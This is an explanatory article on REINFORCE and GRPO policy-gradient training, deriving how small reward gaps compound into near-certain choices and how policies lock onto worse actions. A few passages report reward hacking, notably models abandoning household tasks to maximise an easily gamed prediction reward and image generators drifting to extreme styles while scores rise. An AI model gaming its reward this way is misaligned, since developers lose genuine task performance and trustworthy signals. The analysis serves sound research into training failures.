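# REINFORCE policy gradients and how small reward differences become dominant behaviour

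## What REINFORCE does

REINFORCE is a rule for training systems that choose their actions partly at random. The system acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its internal parameters to make that action more or less likely, in proportion to the reward. Williams (1992) named the rule and proved its central property in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*. REINFORCE is a policy-gradient method, which means it adjusts the probabilities of actions directly. Policy-gradient methods are part of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from the results of its own trials. Developers now use methods derived from REINFORCE to train large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

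Each update changes the probabilities from which the system draws its next action. When an action becomes slightly more likely, the system samples it more often and so updates it more often. A small difference in average reward can compound in this way until one behaviour dominates. Under some conditions, a difference due only to chance can do the same. Both effects follow from the form of the update, which can be derived using a choice between just two responses.

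### One prompt, two responses

Suppose that a language model receives the prompt "Suggest a name for my cat" and has only two possible responses, "Milo" (A) and "Luna" (B). Its policy is the probability distribution from which it picks: π(A) and π(B), which add up to 1. The model computes these from two unnormalised scores, the logits z(A) and z(B), by means of the softmax function:

π(A) = exp z(A) / (exp z(A) + exp z(B))

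Each response's probability depends only on the difference between the two logits, because adding the same amount to both doesn't change the probabilities. Equal logits give each response 50%. If A's logit is higher by 1, A's probability is 73%. A difference of 3 raises it to 95%, and a difference of 5 raises it to 99.3%. No finite difference gives 100%, so a softmax policy always leaves each response some probability, though it can be too small for the response to appear in training.

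Training runs in a loop. The model samples a response from its current policy, a user or a program scores it, the update changes the logits, and the model samples again from the changed policy. This is called on-policy sampling. In supervised fine-tuning, the model instead imitates a fixed set of example responses.

### From expected reward to an update

The quantity to raise is the expected reward, the average over everything the policy might do:

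J = Σ π(a) r(a)

Here the sum runs over all actions a, and r(a) is the reward for a. Its gradient, written ∇J, is the direction of change in the parameters that raises J fastest. The rewards do not depend on the parameters, so

∇J = Σ r(a) ∇π(a)

For two responses anyone could compute this sum. A real language model has more possible responses than any computer could list, and the reward for most of them is unknown. The way round this is the log-derivative identity. Since the derivative of log x is 1/x, ∇ log π(a) = ∇π(a) / π(a), and therefore ∇π(a) = π(a) ∇ log π(a). Substituting gives

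∇J = Σ π(a) r(a) ∇ log π(a)

The factor π(a) has reappeared in front, which makes the sum an average over actions drawn from the policy itself. One sampled action now yields an estimate of the gradient that is right on average, however noisy it may be in the single case. REINFORCE takes a step along that estimate:

change in parameters = α (r − b) ∇ log π(a)

REINFORCE samples an action, finds the direction that would make that action more likely, and moves the policy's parameters in that direction by an amount proportional to the reward. The learning rate α scales the step. The vector ∇ log π(a) is the score function, which Williams called the characteristic eligibility. The baseline b is zero for now. REINFORCE stands for "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor × Offset Reinforcement × Characteristic Eligibility", which describes the formula.

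REINFORCE only requires that someone or something can score the responses the model produces. It doesn't require a formula for the reward or an explanation of why one response earned more than another.

### One update with numbers

Suppose responses A and B both start at a probability of 50%, with logits z(A) and z(B) equal to 0. A earns a reward of 1, B earns 0, and the learning rate is 0.1. When a softmax policy samples A, the score function is the gradient of log π(A), which is 1 − π(A) with respect to z(A) and −π(B) with respect to z(B). At the start, these derivatives are 0.5 and −0.5.

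If the model samples A, z(A) rises by 0.1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.05 and z(B) falls by 0.05. z(A) is now 0.1 higher than z(B), and the probability of A rises from 50% to about 52.5%. If the model samples B, the reward is 0, so the update is 0 and nothing changes. Each case has a probability of one half, so the gap grows by 0.05 on average.

The exact gradient gives the same figure. Here J is π(A), whose derivative is π(A)(1 − π(A)) = 0.25 with respect to z(A) and −0.25 with respect to z(B). With the learning rate applied, z(A) rises by 0.025 and z(B) falls by 0.025, so A's lead grows by 0.05. No single sampled update equals this average, because one is twice as large and the other is zero.

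### Baselines and advantages

A baseline is a number subtracted from the reward before the update. It leaves the expected gradient unchanged, as long as its value does not depend on which action the model happened to sample. Its contribution to the average update is

Σ π(a) b ∇ log π(a) = b Σ ∇π(a) = b ∇ Σ π(a)

and since the probabilities always add up to 1, this is b ∇1 = 0.

The usual baseline is an estimate of the average reward under the current policy. Subtracting it from an action's reward gives the advantage, which then multiplies the score function. In the example, the average is 0.5, so A has an advantage of 0.5 and B has an advantage of −0.5. Sampling B now changes the policy, because the negative advantage lowers z(B) and raises z(A).

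| Sampled response | Growth of A's lead, baseline 0 | Growth of A's lead, baseline 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| B | 0 | 0.05 |
| Average | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The average is the same in both columns. Only the scatter around it differs, and that difference matters a good deal over many updates. An advantage also changes as the policy changes. Once A's probability reaches 90%, the average reward is 0.9, so A's advantage has shrunk to 0.1 and B's has fallen to −0.9, although the reward gap between the two responses is still 1.

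### How the rule reaches language models

A language model does not pick a whole response from a menu. It writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step, as *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) sets out, the network maps the text so far to a logit for every possible next token, and samples from the resulting softmax distribution. The probability of a response is the product of these token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum:

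log π(response) = log π(token 1) + log π(token 2, given token 1) + …

The score function of the response is then the sum of the score functions of its tokens, and a single reward at the end multiplies all of them. Williams had already described this case, calling it episodic REINFORCE, and found it especially slow because it spreads credit or blame evenly over everything that came before the reward. When a response scores well, the update raises the probability of both the step that earned the reward and any incidental phrase that appeared with it. Separating the two takes many samples, including some in which the phrase appears without the reward.

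In 1999, Sutton, McAllester and colleagues proved the policy gradient theorem, the general result for chains of actions, in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*. The theorem expresses the gradient of long-run reward as a sum over situations and actions. Each term is the action's value times the gradient of its probability, weighted by how often the policy reaches that situation. Changing the policy also changes which situations arise, but the formula has no term for that effect, which would be very hard to estimate. Sutton and colleagues were not recommending plain REINFORCE, which they described as much slower than methods that learn a value function (a running prediction of future reward) and as having attracted little attention.

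Language models revived REINFORCE. The standard method for training them on human preferences had been Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which trains a second network, the critic, to predict reward from partial responses. The critic makes gradient estimates less noisy. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) argued that language models hardly need this, because a pretrained model already concentrates its probability on a few sensible tokens at each step, while a randomly initialised network explores blindly and produces very noisy estimates. In the paper's experiments, a basic REINFORCE-style policy gradient beat PPO in every pairing of model and dataset, by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate. Treating the whole response as one action also worked as well as treating each token as one, which gives some support for reasoning about language models through examples as small as the two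 cat names.

The reward usually comes from either a reward model or an automatic check. A reward model is a network that scores responses. It is trained on pairs of responses to the same prompt, and learns to give a higher score to the one a human annotator preferred. Its scores are graded, and a small difference between two of them may not reflect anything the annotators cared about. A reward from an automatic check, such as comparing a final answer with the known solution or running a program's tests, is called a verifiable reward. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) defines it as 1 for a response that passes and 0 for one that fails. Expected reward then equals the probability of a correct response, and the gradient has the REINFORCE form derived above.

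### Group Relative Policy Optimization

The best-known descendant of REINFORCE for language models is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and went on to use it for a much larger general model, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The motive was cost, since PPO's critic is typically about as large as the model in training. GRPO drops the critic and takes its baseline from a group of responses to the same prompt. The advantage of response i is

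Âᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

and every token of the response receives this same value. If one response in a group of four is correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the correct response gets an advantage of 1.73 and each of the others −0.58. If all four are correct, or none, every advantage is zero. The prompt then teaches the model nothing in that round, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out, apart from any penalty on moving away from the starting model.

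The group mean does not strictly meet the condition on baselines, because it includes the reward of the response it is subtracted from. For a group of size G, subtracting the full group mean gives exactly (1 − 1/G) times the result of subtracting the mean of the other responses, so the step is only slightly smaller. When the formula also divides by the standard deviation, the error is less simple, but *SocialRL* (2026) proves that it still shrinks in proportion to 1/G. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64.

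Dividing by the standard deviation has a larger effect. In a group of two, it discards the size of the reward difference and keeps only the sign. Rewards of 0.51 and 0.50 have a mean of 0.505 and a standard deviation of 0.005, so the advantages are +1 and −1, the same as for rewards of 1 and 0. *GradAlign* (2026) uses this fact to show that normalisation can change the direction of the expected update as well as its length. For example, if three equally likely responses have rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0, the true gradient raises the logit of the second because its reward is well above average. The normalised update for groups of two leaves that logit unchanged on average, because the second response scores higher than one of the others and lower than the other. When rewards are only 0 or 1, the direction stays the same and the division acts as an adjustable step size for each prompt, which is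 how *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) interprets it. But with graded scores from a reward model, a trivial difference within a group can produce a full-sized update before any compounding begins.

GRPO also inherits from PPO a limit on how far one batch of samples can move the policy. Sampling is expensive, so implementations often make several updates from the same batch, and after the first of these the samples no longer come from the current policy. To correct for this, GRPO multiplies each advantage by the ratio ρ of the token's probability under the current policy to its probability when sampled. It then maximises the average of

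min( ρ Â, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Â )

where clip holds ρ between the two bounds. With ε = 0.2, a token with a positive advantage stops receiving any push once its probability has grown by a fifth, and one with a negative advantage stops once it has lost a fifth. The limit is proportional: a token at 50% can climb to 60% before the clip takes hold, and a token at 1% only to 1.2%. *DeepSeekMath* subtracts a further penalty for departing from a reference model.

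The effect of clipping depends on the set-up. On the first update from a batch, ρ equals 1, so clipping has no effect and GRPO reduces to REINFORCE with a group baseline and a rescaled step. *DeepSeekMath* made only one update per batch, so this was true throughout its training. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) treats eight updates per batch, with ε at 0.2, as the standard GRPO configuration. Ahmadian and colleagues found that clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average in their PPO runs, and that removing it made no meaningful difference to learning.

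### The older learning automata

Rules of this kind predate neural networks trained by reinforcement. From the 1950s, mathematical psychologists, and later control engineers, studied learning automata, which are simple devices that choose at random among a few actions, receive a favourable or unfavourable response, and adjust the probability of choosing each action. Narendra and Thathachar (1974), in *Learning Automata A Survey*, compare the arrangement to a student whose teacher sometimes marks right answers wrong and wrong answers right.

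One of these rules, linear reward-inaction, changes the action probabilities only after a favourable response. The automaton then multiplies the probability of every action it did not choose by 1 − a, where a is a small step size, and adds the probability removed to the action it chose. With a = 0.1, a favourable response raises the chosen action's probability from 50% to 55%. Williams showed that the two-action version is a special case of REINFORCE, with a baseline of zero and a learning rate that varies with the probabilities. His theorem therefore applies, and the expected change is always towards the better action.

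The expected probability of choosing the better action rises at every step, but it can level off below 1. If the automaton ends up always choosing the better action in 95 runs out of 100 and always choosing the worse one in the other 5, the expected probability climbs to 0.95 and stays there. Early researchers concluded that because the expected probability keeps rising and cannot exceed 1, it must tend to 1. Narendra and Thathachar list this among the mistaken arguments in their field. Kaelbling (1996), in *Learning Automata*, summarises what later work established: the rule always settles on a single action, though not always the correct one, and a small enough step makes the error as rare as one likes. Smaller steps also make learning slower. Narendra and Thathachar observe that changing the parameters of such a scheme to speed up learning almost invariably makes it more likely to settle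 on the wrong action.

Williams compared the process to a biased random walk between two barriers, which stops permanently when it reaches either one. The bias favours one barrier, but some walks still end at the other. He had no general theory of where REINFORCE ends up, only simulations and this one well-understood case. He conjectured that the wider family behaves similarly, reaching a local maximum of expected reward in most runs but getting stuck elsewhere with a probability that is "typically comfortably small".

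## How a small reward gap becomes a near-certain choice

Suppose that a reward model always gives "Milo" a score of 0.51 and "Luna" a score of 0.50. The reward gap, meaning the difference in average reward between the two responses, is 0.01. If training goes on for long enough, REINFORCE still produces a model that almost always answers "Milo". The argument for this has four premises:

1. Expected reward is a weighted average of the rewards, with the probabilities as weights. Here it equals 0.50 + 0.01π(A), which is highest when π(A) is 1. More generally, if one action has a higher reward than every other, moving probability to it from any other action raises the average, so the best policy always picks it.
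2. With two actions, each update on average raises the probability of the better one.
3. The model draws its next samples from the updated policy, so each update adds to the lead that earlier ones built up.
4. The average update shrinks to zero only as one action's probability approaches 1, so nothing halts the policy at 60% or 90%.

If all four hold, the size of the gap affects how fast the policy changes but not where it ends up. Developers can change the final policy by changing the objective, for example by adding a KL penalty, which grows as the policy moves away from a reference model. With three or more actions, the policy can also shift towards a worse action at first.

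### How fast each logit moves

The speed depends on the softmax function. Take the advantages as exact, so that an action's advantage is r(a) − J. When the model samples a, the update changes z(a) by α(1 − π(a))(r(a) − J). When it samples a different action b, the update changes z(a) by −απ(a)(r(b) − J). Weighting each case by its probability gives the average change in z(a):

α [ π(a)(1 − π(a))(r(a) − J) − π(a) Σ π(b)(r(b) − J) ]

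where the sum runs over every action except a. Advantages average to zero under the policy, so this sum equals −π(a)(r(a) − J). Substituting it cancels the terms in π(a)² and leaves απ(a)(r(a) − J). If the updates are small, a long series of them behaves like continuous motion:

dz(a)/dt = π(a)(r(a) − J)

Here t is the learning rate times the number of updates. Each action's logit changes at a rate equal to the action's probability times its advantage.

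The factor π(a) makes the expected update larger for actions that the model already samples often. If a response has a probability of 50% and an advantage of 0.01, its logit rises at a rate of 0.005. A response with a probability of 0.1% and an advantage of 1 has a hundred times the advantage, but its logit rises at a rate of only 0.001, a fifth as fast.

### The two-action case

With two actions the equation has an exact solution. Write p for the probability of the better action and d for the reward gap. The better action's advantage is d(1 − p) and the other's is −dp, so one logit rises at the rate dp(1 − p) and the other falls at the same rate. Their difference, x, is the log-odds of the better action, log(p/(1 − p)), and it grows at the rate

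dx/dt = 2dp(1 − p)

*A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) obtains the same average motion for rewards with random noise added. When each choice has a 50% probability and the reward gap is 1, the rate is 0.5, so a learning rate of 0.1 gives growth of 0.05 per update, as in the cat-name example.

In terms of x, p(1 − p) is 1/(2 + 2 cosh x), where cosh x is (eˣ + e⁻ˣ)/2. Rearranging gives (1 + cosh x) dx = d dt, and integrating both sides from a start at 50%, where x is 0, gives

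x + sinh x = dt

where sinh x is (eˣ − e⁻ˣ)/2. A probability of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, so x is log 9, or 2.2. Its sinh is 4.4, and the two add up to 6.6. The policy therefore reaches 90% when t is 6.6/d. It reaches 99% at 54/d and 99.9% at 506/d. For a gap of 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.1, these times come to about 6,600, 54,000 and 506,000 updates.

The solution depends on the gap and the time only through their product. Halving the gap therefore doubles the time needed to reach each point on the path, but doesn't change the path or where it ends.

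The last few percentage points take most of the time. Once the model answers "Milo" 99% of the time, "Milo" is hardly better than the average response, so sampling it produces a tiny update. Sampling "Luna" would produce a larger update, but the model rarely does so. Progress is also slow when the better response starts out rare. If it starts at 0.1%, it takes a time of 506/d just to reach 50%, because the model seldom samples it.

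For large t, the odds of the better action are close to 2dt, so the probability of the worse one is about 1/(2dt). Each use of the worse action reduces the reward by d, so the average loss is about 1/(2t), which does not depend on the gap d. With a smaller gap, the policy keeps choosing the worse action for longer but loses less reward each time.

Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, proved that this pattern holds for any number of actions. With exact gradients, the shortfall from the best possible reward falls at least as fast as a constant divided by the number of updates, a rate written as O(1/t). They also proved a lower bound of the same form, so the plain method cannot converge at a faster rate. The constant in the upper bound is at most 5K² when K actions start with equal probabilities and the learning rate is 0.4.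 From other starting points it can be enormous, because it depends on how rare the best action becomes during training.

### The natural gradient and replicator dynamics

The slow finish comes from the softmax function. When p is close to 0 or 1, changing a logit hardly changes the probabilities, so the ordinary gradient shrinks. The natural gradient corrects for this by measuring a step's size by how much it changes the distribution, not the logits.

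For a softmax policy, the ordinary gradient is the list of rewards multiplied by a matrix that describes how the probabilities respond to the logits. The natural gradient multiplies this by the inverse of that matrix, which leaves only the rewards, apart from a shift common to all logits that has no effect on the policy. Each logit therefore rises at a rate equal to its action's reward, and the log-odds between two actions grow at a rate equal to their reward gap d, whatever their current probabilities. Going from 50% to 99% takes 4.6/d, compared with 54/d under the ordinary gradient, and going from 0.1% to 50% takes 6.9/d, compared with 506/d.

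The probabilities themselves follow

dπ(a)/dt = π(a)(r(a) − J)

This is the replicator equation from biology, where π(a) is the share of a population that belongs to type a and r(a) is that type's fitness. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) compares GRPO to natural selection, in which types with above-average fitness grow in number and the others decline. A type with a very small fitness advantage still takes over the whole population if nothing else intervenes.

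Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, describe a feedback loop in which a response that is slightly ahead receives larger updates and so pulls further ahead. Their abstract describes this as exponential divergence at a rate set by the reward difference, which is correct for the natural gradient. For ordinary softmax training, however, they derive the equation above, in which the growth of the log-odds speeds up only until the better action reaches 50% and then slows down. The policy approaches certainty either way, but ordinary softmax training takes 73 times as long as the natural gradient to get from 50% to 99.9%.

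A neural network follows neither equation exactly, because its parameters affect many logits at once.

### How GRPO can erase the smallness of a gap

Based on these figures, a reward gap of 0.01 looks harmless in most training runs. It can be harmful under GRPO, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the overall scale of the reward differences in groups of any size.

Take a group of eight responses in which one scores 0.51 and seven score 0.50. The mean is 0.50125 and the standard deviation is about 0.0033. The higher-scoring response gets an advantage of about 2.65 and each of the others about −0.38. If the scores had been 1 and 0, the mean would be 0.125, the standard deviation about 0.33, and the advantages would again be 2.65 and −0.38. (Some implementations use the sample standard deviation, which gives 2.47 and −0.35 in both cases.)

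The two-action equation shows how much faster this is. In groups of two, the log-odds move on average exactly as they would under REINFORCE with a gap of 1. In very large groups, the standard deviation is d√(p(1 − p)), so d cancels and the log-odds grow at the rate 2√(p(1 − p)), which gives the solution 2 sinh(x/2) = t. The table gives the t at which a response that starts at 50% reaches each probability, when the gap is 0.01 and nothing else affects the scores.

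| Update rule | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 664 | 5,409 | 50,641 |
| Natural gradient | 220 | 460 | 691 |
| GRPO, groups of two | 6.6 | 54 | 506 |
| GRPO, very large groups | 2.7 | 9.8 | 32 |

Both GRPO rows would be the same for a gap of 1 or a gap of 0.0001.

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) tested the effect on language models that carried out simulated household tasks. A model earned 10 for completing a task and 0 for failing, plus a small reward for correctly predicting what it would observe next. When every attempt in a group failed, the attempts differed in little except the prediction reward, and the division turned that small reward into a full-sized advantage. Wang multiplied the prediction reward by 0.01, 0.03 or 0.1, and training collapsed in all three cases, with the models completing 0% or 1% of their tasks by the end. Their prediction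 accuracy rose towards 100% because they had settled into situations where their observations were easy to predict. Removing only the division restored the success rate to that of models trained without the prediction reward.

That last comparison changed one thing at a time, so it is good evidence that the division was responsible, but it doesn't mean that every small reward will take over. In each collapse that Wang observed, the model could also raise the small reward through its own behaviour, and that reward kept varying within groups while it dominated the advantages. Without those conditions, there is no lasting gap to amplify.

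Image generators provide a second, weaker case. *Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models often give nearly identical scores to similar images, and that training on the normalised scores pushed the generators towards extreme styles. One reward model led to unnaturally dark pictures and another to oversaturated ones, while the scores kept rising. The paper calls the inflated differences an "illusory advantage". Comparing images in pairs and using each image's win rate as its reward reduced the problem. But a win rate also ignores the size of a difference, so the improvement may be due more to the reliability of pairwise comparisons than to any restoration of scale.

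### Dropping the division

The more direct remedy is to skip the division by the standard deviation. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposed this in a variant called Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), which also skips a division by response length. In the group of eight, the advantages become 0.00875 and −0.00125, a hundredth of what they would be with rewards of 1 and 0.

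Liu and colleagues were concerned with a different problem, which is that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts that the model nearly always or almost never answers correctly. With pass-or-fail rewards, the standard deviation is smallest for those prompts. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) derives the weight as 1/√(p(1 − p)), where p is the success rate. Raising the success rate by one percentage point counts five times as much on a prompt that the model solves 1% of the time as on one it solves half the time. The two methods have the same endpoint, with every prompt solved, but differ in which prompts they give the most weight during training.

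Training can end in a mixture of answers rather than a near-certain choice when a response's reward depends on the other responses in its group. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) studies a diversity bonus that leads training to settle on a mixture of two answers. Dividing by the standard deviation shifted that mixture by up to 0.19, and the mixtures in trained models with 9 billion parameters were within 0.01 of the predicted values.

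The effect of dropping the division depends on the rewards. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that dropping it improved both the quality and the variety of responses when the scores came from a reward model, but made little difference when the rewards were sparse and noise-free. This would make sense if the division does harm by enlarging differences that the reward model cannot measure reliably.

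Dropping the division does not fully restore the effect of a gap's size, because the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes, may rescale the gradients again. Adam, commonly used for language models, divides a running average of each parameter's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. If every reward difference shrinks by a factor of 100, the top and bottom of that fraction both shrink by about 100, so the steps stay almost the same size.

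Adam scales updates using gradients from many prompts and earlier updates, whereas GRPO divides by the standard deviation of rewards within a single group. Under Adam, a small gap on one prompt therefore stays small relative to larger gaps on other prompts. Adam is most likely to amplify a small gap when all the reward differences are small. This could happen late in training, once the model has learned the choices with large gaps and their gradients have shrunk.

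### Noisy and mistaken rewards

So far the scores have been fixed. If they instead fluctuate around averages of 0.51 and 0.50, the average REINFORCE update stays the same, but any single run can stray from the average path.

Baudry, Johnson and colleagues, in *Does Stochastic Gradient really succeed for Bandits?*, studied two actions with noisy rewards between −1 and 1 and one sample per update. They found that the learning rate has a critical value close to the reward gap, d. Below it, the total reward lost by choosing the worse action grows only logarithmically with the number of samples. Above it, on some problems, a run of bad luck can make the better action so rare that the model hardly samples it again before training ends. A small gap therefore slows training both by weakening each update and by requiring a smaller learning rate. If the learning rate equals the gap, the average path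 takes about 6.6/d² updates to reach a 90% probability of choosing the better action, or 66,000 for a gap of 0.01. Averaging many samples in each update allows a larger learning rate.

*Small steps no more* (2025) proves that, given unlimited time, the policy converges on the best action at any constant learning rate. In its simulations, though, large learning rates led policies to commit early to one action and then make little progress for long periods. With many actions, the safe learning rate can be much lower, of the order of d². Lattimore constructs a case with two almost equally good actions and many bad ones, in which the policy picks one of the good actions more or less at random while abandoning the bad ones.

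Noise also limits how much GRPO's division can magnify a gap. In the table above, only the choice of name affected the score, but in a real response everything else the model writes affects it too. If those other differences give the scores within a group a standard deviation of 0.1, a gap of 0.01 behaves like a gap of about 0.1. The change is then ten times faster than without the division, but much slower than in the table. A small preference grows fastest when the responses in a group would otherwise score nearly the same.

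Systematic errors, by contrast, change the gap itself. If an automatic check passes 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, their average rewards are 0.9 and 0.3, so the gap is 0.6 instead of 1 and training still favours correct answers. If the check passed wrong answers more often than correct ones, the gap would be negative and wrong answers would take over. Rad and colleagues derived this result for GRPO and tested it by corrupting the rewards of a 3-billion-parameter model that was learning to write Python. Accuracy rose when the check was better than chance and fell when it was worse, with a sharp change between the two. Training depends on the gap in the scores the model receives, so if a reward model overrates a phrase by 0.01 on average, the phrase has a reward gap of 0.01.

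### Gaps that change sign between prompts

A joke may raise the score of a casual answer but lower the score of a medical one. A model with separate logits for the two kinds of prompt would learn to joke in casual answers but not in medical ones.

A neural network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so an update on one prompt can change its behaviour on another. In the extreme case, a single pair of logits determines the choice on every prompt, and d in the two-action equation becomes the average gap over all prompts. Suppose a joke raises the reward by 0.1 on 51% of prompts and lowers it by 0.1 on the other 49%. The average gap is 0.002, so the policy ends up joking on every prompt, including the 49% where jokes lower the reward. The better a real network can distinguish the two kinds of prompt, the less it jokes on that 49%.

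Under this kind of sharing, GRPO's division can change which behaviour the model learns, as well as how fast it learns. Suppose that a joke raises the reward by 0.01 on 60% of prompts and lowers it by 0.5 on the other 40%. The average gap is −0.194, so REINFORCE removes the jokes, as does GRPO without the division. With the division, if nothing else affects the scores within a group, GRPO gives the gain of 0.01 and the loss of 0.5 the same weight. The outcome then depends only on which kind of prompt is more common, so the model learns to joke everywhere, which lowers the reward by an average of 0.194 per response.

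Conflicts between prompts can also keep a policy from converging on a single action. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) studies a modified policy gradient that gives little weight to rare actions with negative advantages. It includes an exact example in which shared parameters and conflicting advantages hold the method at a suboptimal mixture of actions. In experiments with a small network and images of handwritten digits, the method still recovered from bad starting points faster than the ordinary gradient.

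### Training that stops early

The claim that the gap has no effect on the destination is about unlimited training. In a run of fixed length, the size of the gap matters a great deal. With a learning rate of 0.1 and 1,000 updates, t is 100. Starting from 50%, the two-action equation gives these results:

| Reward gap | Probability of the better response after t = 100 |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 51% |
| 0.01 | 62% |
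| 0.1 | 94% |
| 1 | 99.5% |

The starting probability matters even more. A response with a gap of 1 that starts at 0.1% reaches only about 0.125% in the same time, while the response with a gap of 0.01 that starts at 50% gains 12 percentage points. A short run therefore mostly strengthens behaviours that the model already shows fairly often. This conclusion depends on the update rule as well as the rewards, because under the natural gradient the rare response would be close to 100% after the same time.

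Developers often judge progress from the average reward. *Predictable GRPO* (Ghosh, Nimmaturi and colleagues, 2026) models this reward as starting slowly, rising rapidly and then levelling off, and its formula closely fitted the training curves of three models. The paper attributes the slow start to momentum in the optimiser, but the two-action equation also produces a slow start without momentum when the better response is rare at first.

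Choices with small reward gaps may still be changing when the reward curve looks flat and it seems natural to stop training. If the model goes from answering "Milo" half the time to answering it every time, the average reward rises only from 0.505 to 0.51.

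## How a policy gets stuck on a worse action

With two actions, each update on average moves probability towards the better one. Adding a third action can make the best action lose probability for thousands of updates while the average reward keeps rising.

A policy is locked in when it samples the alternatives so rarely that training can hardly restore them. Often the policy can still escape, but very slowly. With exact gradient updates and a separate logit for each action, a softmax policy always reaches the best action eventually. Lock-in can also be effectively permanent. A run that learns from sampled responses can settle on the wrong action through bad luck, and GRPO makes no update when every sampled response earns the same reward.

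### The three-action trap

Take three actions with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, and a policy that picks the second-best action 98% of the time. The average reward is 0.893. Each logit changes at a rate equal to the action's probability times its advantage:

| Action | Reward | Probability | Advantage | Rate of change of logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1.0 | 1% | 0.107 | 0.0011 |
| Second-best | 0.9 | 98% | 0.007 | 0.0069 |
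| Worst | 0.1 | 1% | −0.793 | −0.0079 |

The second-best action has a tiny positive advantage because the worst action pulls the average reward below 0.9. On average, each action's logit changes in proportion to its advantage multiplied by its probability. The best action's advantage is 15 times larger than the second-best action's, but the policy picks the best action only 1% of the time and the second-best action almost always. The second-best action's logit therefore rises more than six times as fast, and the best action's probability falls even though its logit is rising. The average reward still increases because the worst action also loses probability.

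The policy begins to escape when the best action's logit rises faster than the second-best's. Let p be the probability of the best action and q that of the worst, both small. The average reward is then about 0.9 + 0.1p − 0.8q. The second-best action's logit rises at a rate of about 0.8q − 0.1p, and the best action's at about 0.1p. The best action's logit therefore rises faster only if 0.2p is greater than 0.8q, which means the best action must be more than four times as likely as the worst.

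Mei and colleagues give the general ratio as (r₂ − r₃) / (2(r₁ − r₂)), where r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the rewards in descending order. A smaller gap between the top two rewards makes the condition harder to meet. With rewards of 1.0, 0.99 and 0.1, the best action must be about 45 times as likely as the worst.

A policy can get stuck on a worse action even if it rarely chooses that action at first. Mei and colleagues started one run with probabilities of 1% for the best action, 5% for the second-best and 94% for the worst. With exact gradients and a learning rate of 0.4, the policy moved towards the second-best action and took more than 7,000 iterations to move away from it. When they swapped the probabilities of the best and second-best actions, the policy was close to optimal after 100 iterations.

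At the start, both of the better actions have large advantages, 0.85 and 0.75. But in the slow run, the second-best action's logit rises more than four times as fast as the best action's because of the popularity effect, which gives a larger expected update to actions the policy already samples often. In the numerical solution, the best action's probability climbs to about 3% as the worst action's falls, then drops below 0.4% while the second-best action's passes 99%. The best action starts to recover only when the worst action's probability has dropped below 0.1%.

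The trap also lengthens the delay caused by a small reward gap. Mei and Osband simulated three actions with rewards of 1, 1 minus the gap, and 0, starting from near certainty on the second-best action. As they reduced the gap from 0.5 to 0.01, the escape time grew faster than 1/gap. The approximate equations above suggest that it grows roughly as 1/gap², so escape takes about a hundred times as long when the gap is ten times smaller, compared with ten times as long when there are only two actions.

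### Certain convergence can take exponentially long

Mei and colleagues' convergence guarantee is consistent with these delays. At a learning rate of 0.4, their O(1/t) bound on the shortfall in reward after t updates is 5/(c²t), where c is the lowest probability the best action reaches during training. In the slow run c is about 0.0036, so the bound takes nearly 4 million updates to fall to 0.1, the difference in reward between the top two actions. The actual run was far quicker, but the formula puts no useful limit on the time because c, though always above zero, can be extremely small.

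*Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2021) constructs a problem in which a policy gets stuck on a worse action. The policy moves through a chain of situations with at most three actions in each. It starts with equal probabilities for the actions in each situation and follows exact gradients. In most situations, the best action leads to more reward only if the policy also acts well in the situations that follow, while another action gives a moderate reward at once. Until the policy has learned those later situations, the best action leads to less reward than the alternative, so the gradient lowers its probability. By the time the best action becomes worthwhile, it is so rare that its logit hardly moves.

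The delays compound along the chain. The number of updates each situation takes is at least roughly the number for the situation two places closer to the end, raised to the power of 1.5. Ignoring constant factors, if one situation takes 1,000 updates, those two, four and six places further from the end take at least 32,000, 5.6 million and 13 billion. The total grows at least exponentially with the length of the chain, but it doesn't contradict the guarantee because it is always finite.

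This is a worst case, with rewards chosen to produce the delay, and it requires a chain of dependent decisions. A single prompt with three possible responses produces only the milder delay described above. Li and colleagues note that the natural gradient avoids the problem, because the number of updates it needs does not depend on the number of situations and grows only polynomially with how far ahead rewards matter.

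### How learning one task can stall another

A policy that rarely succeeds at something gets few successes to learn from. *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) studies how this coupling between performance and learning affects a model that learns several tasks. Its smallest example has two prompts and two actions, with a reward of 1 for the action that matches the prompt and 0 otherwise.

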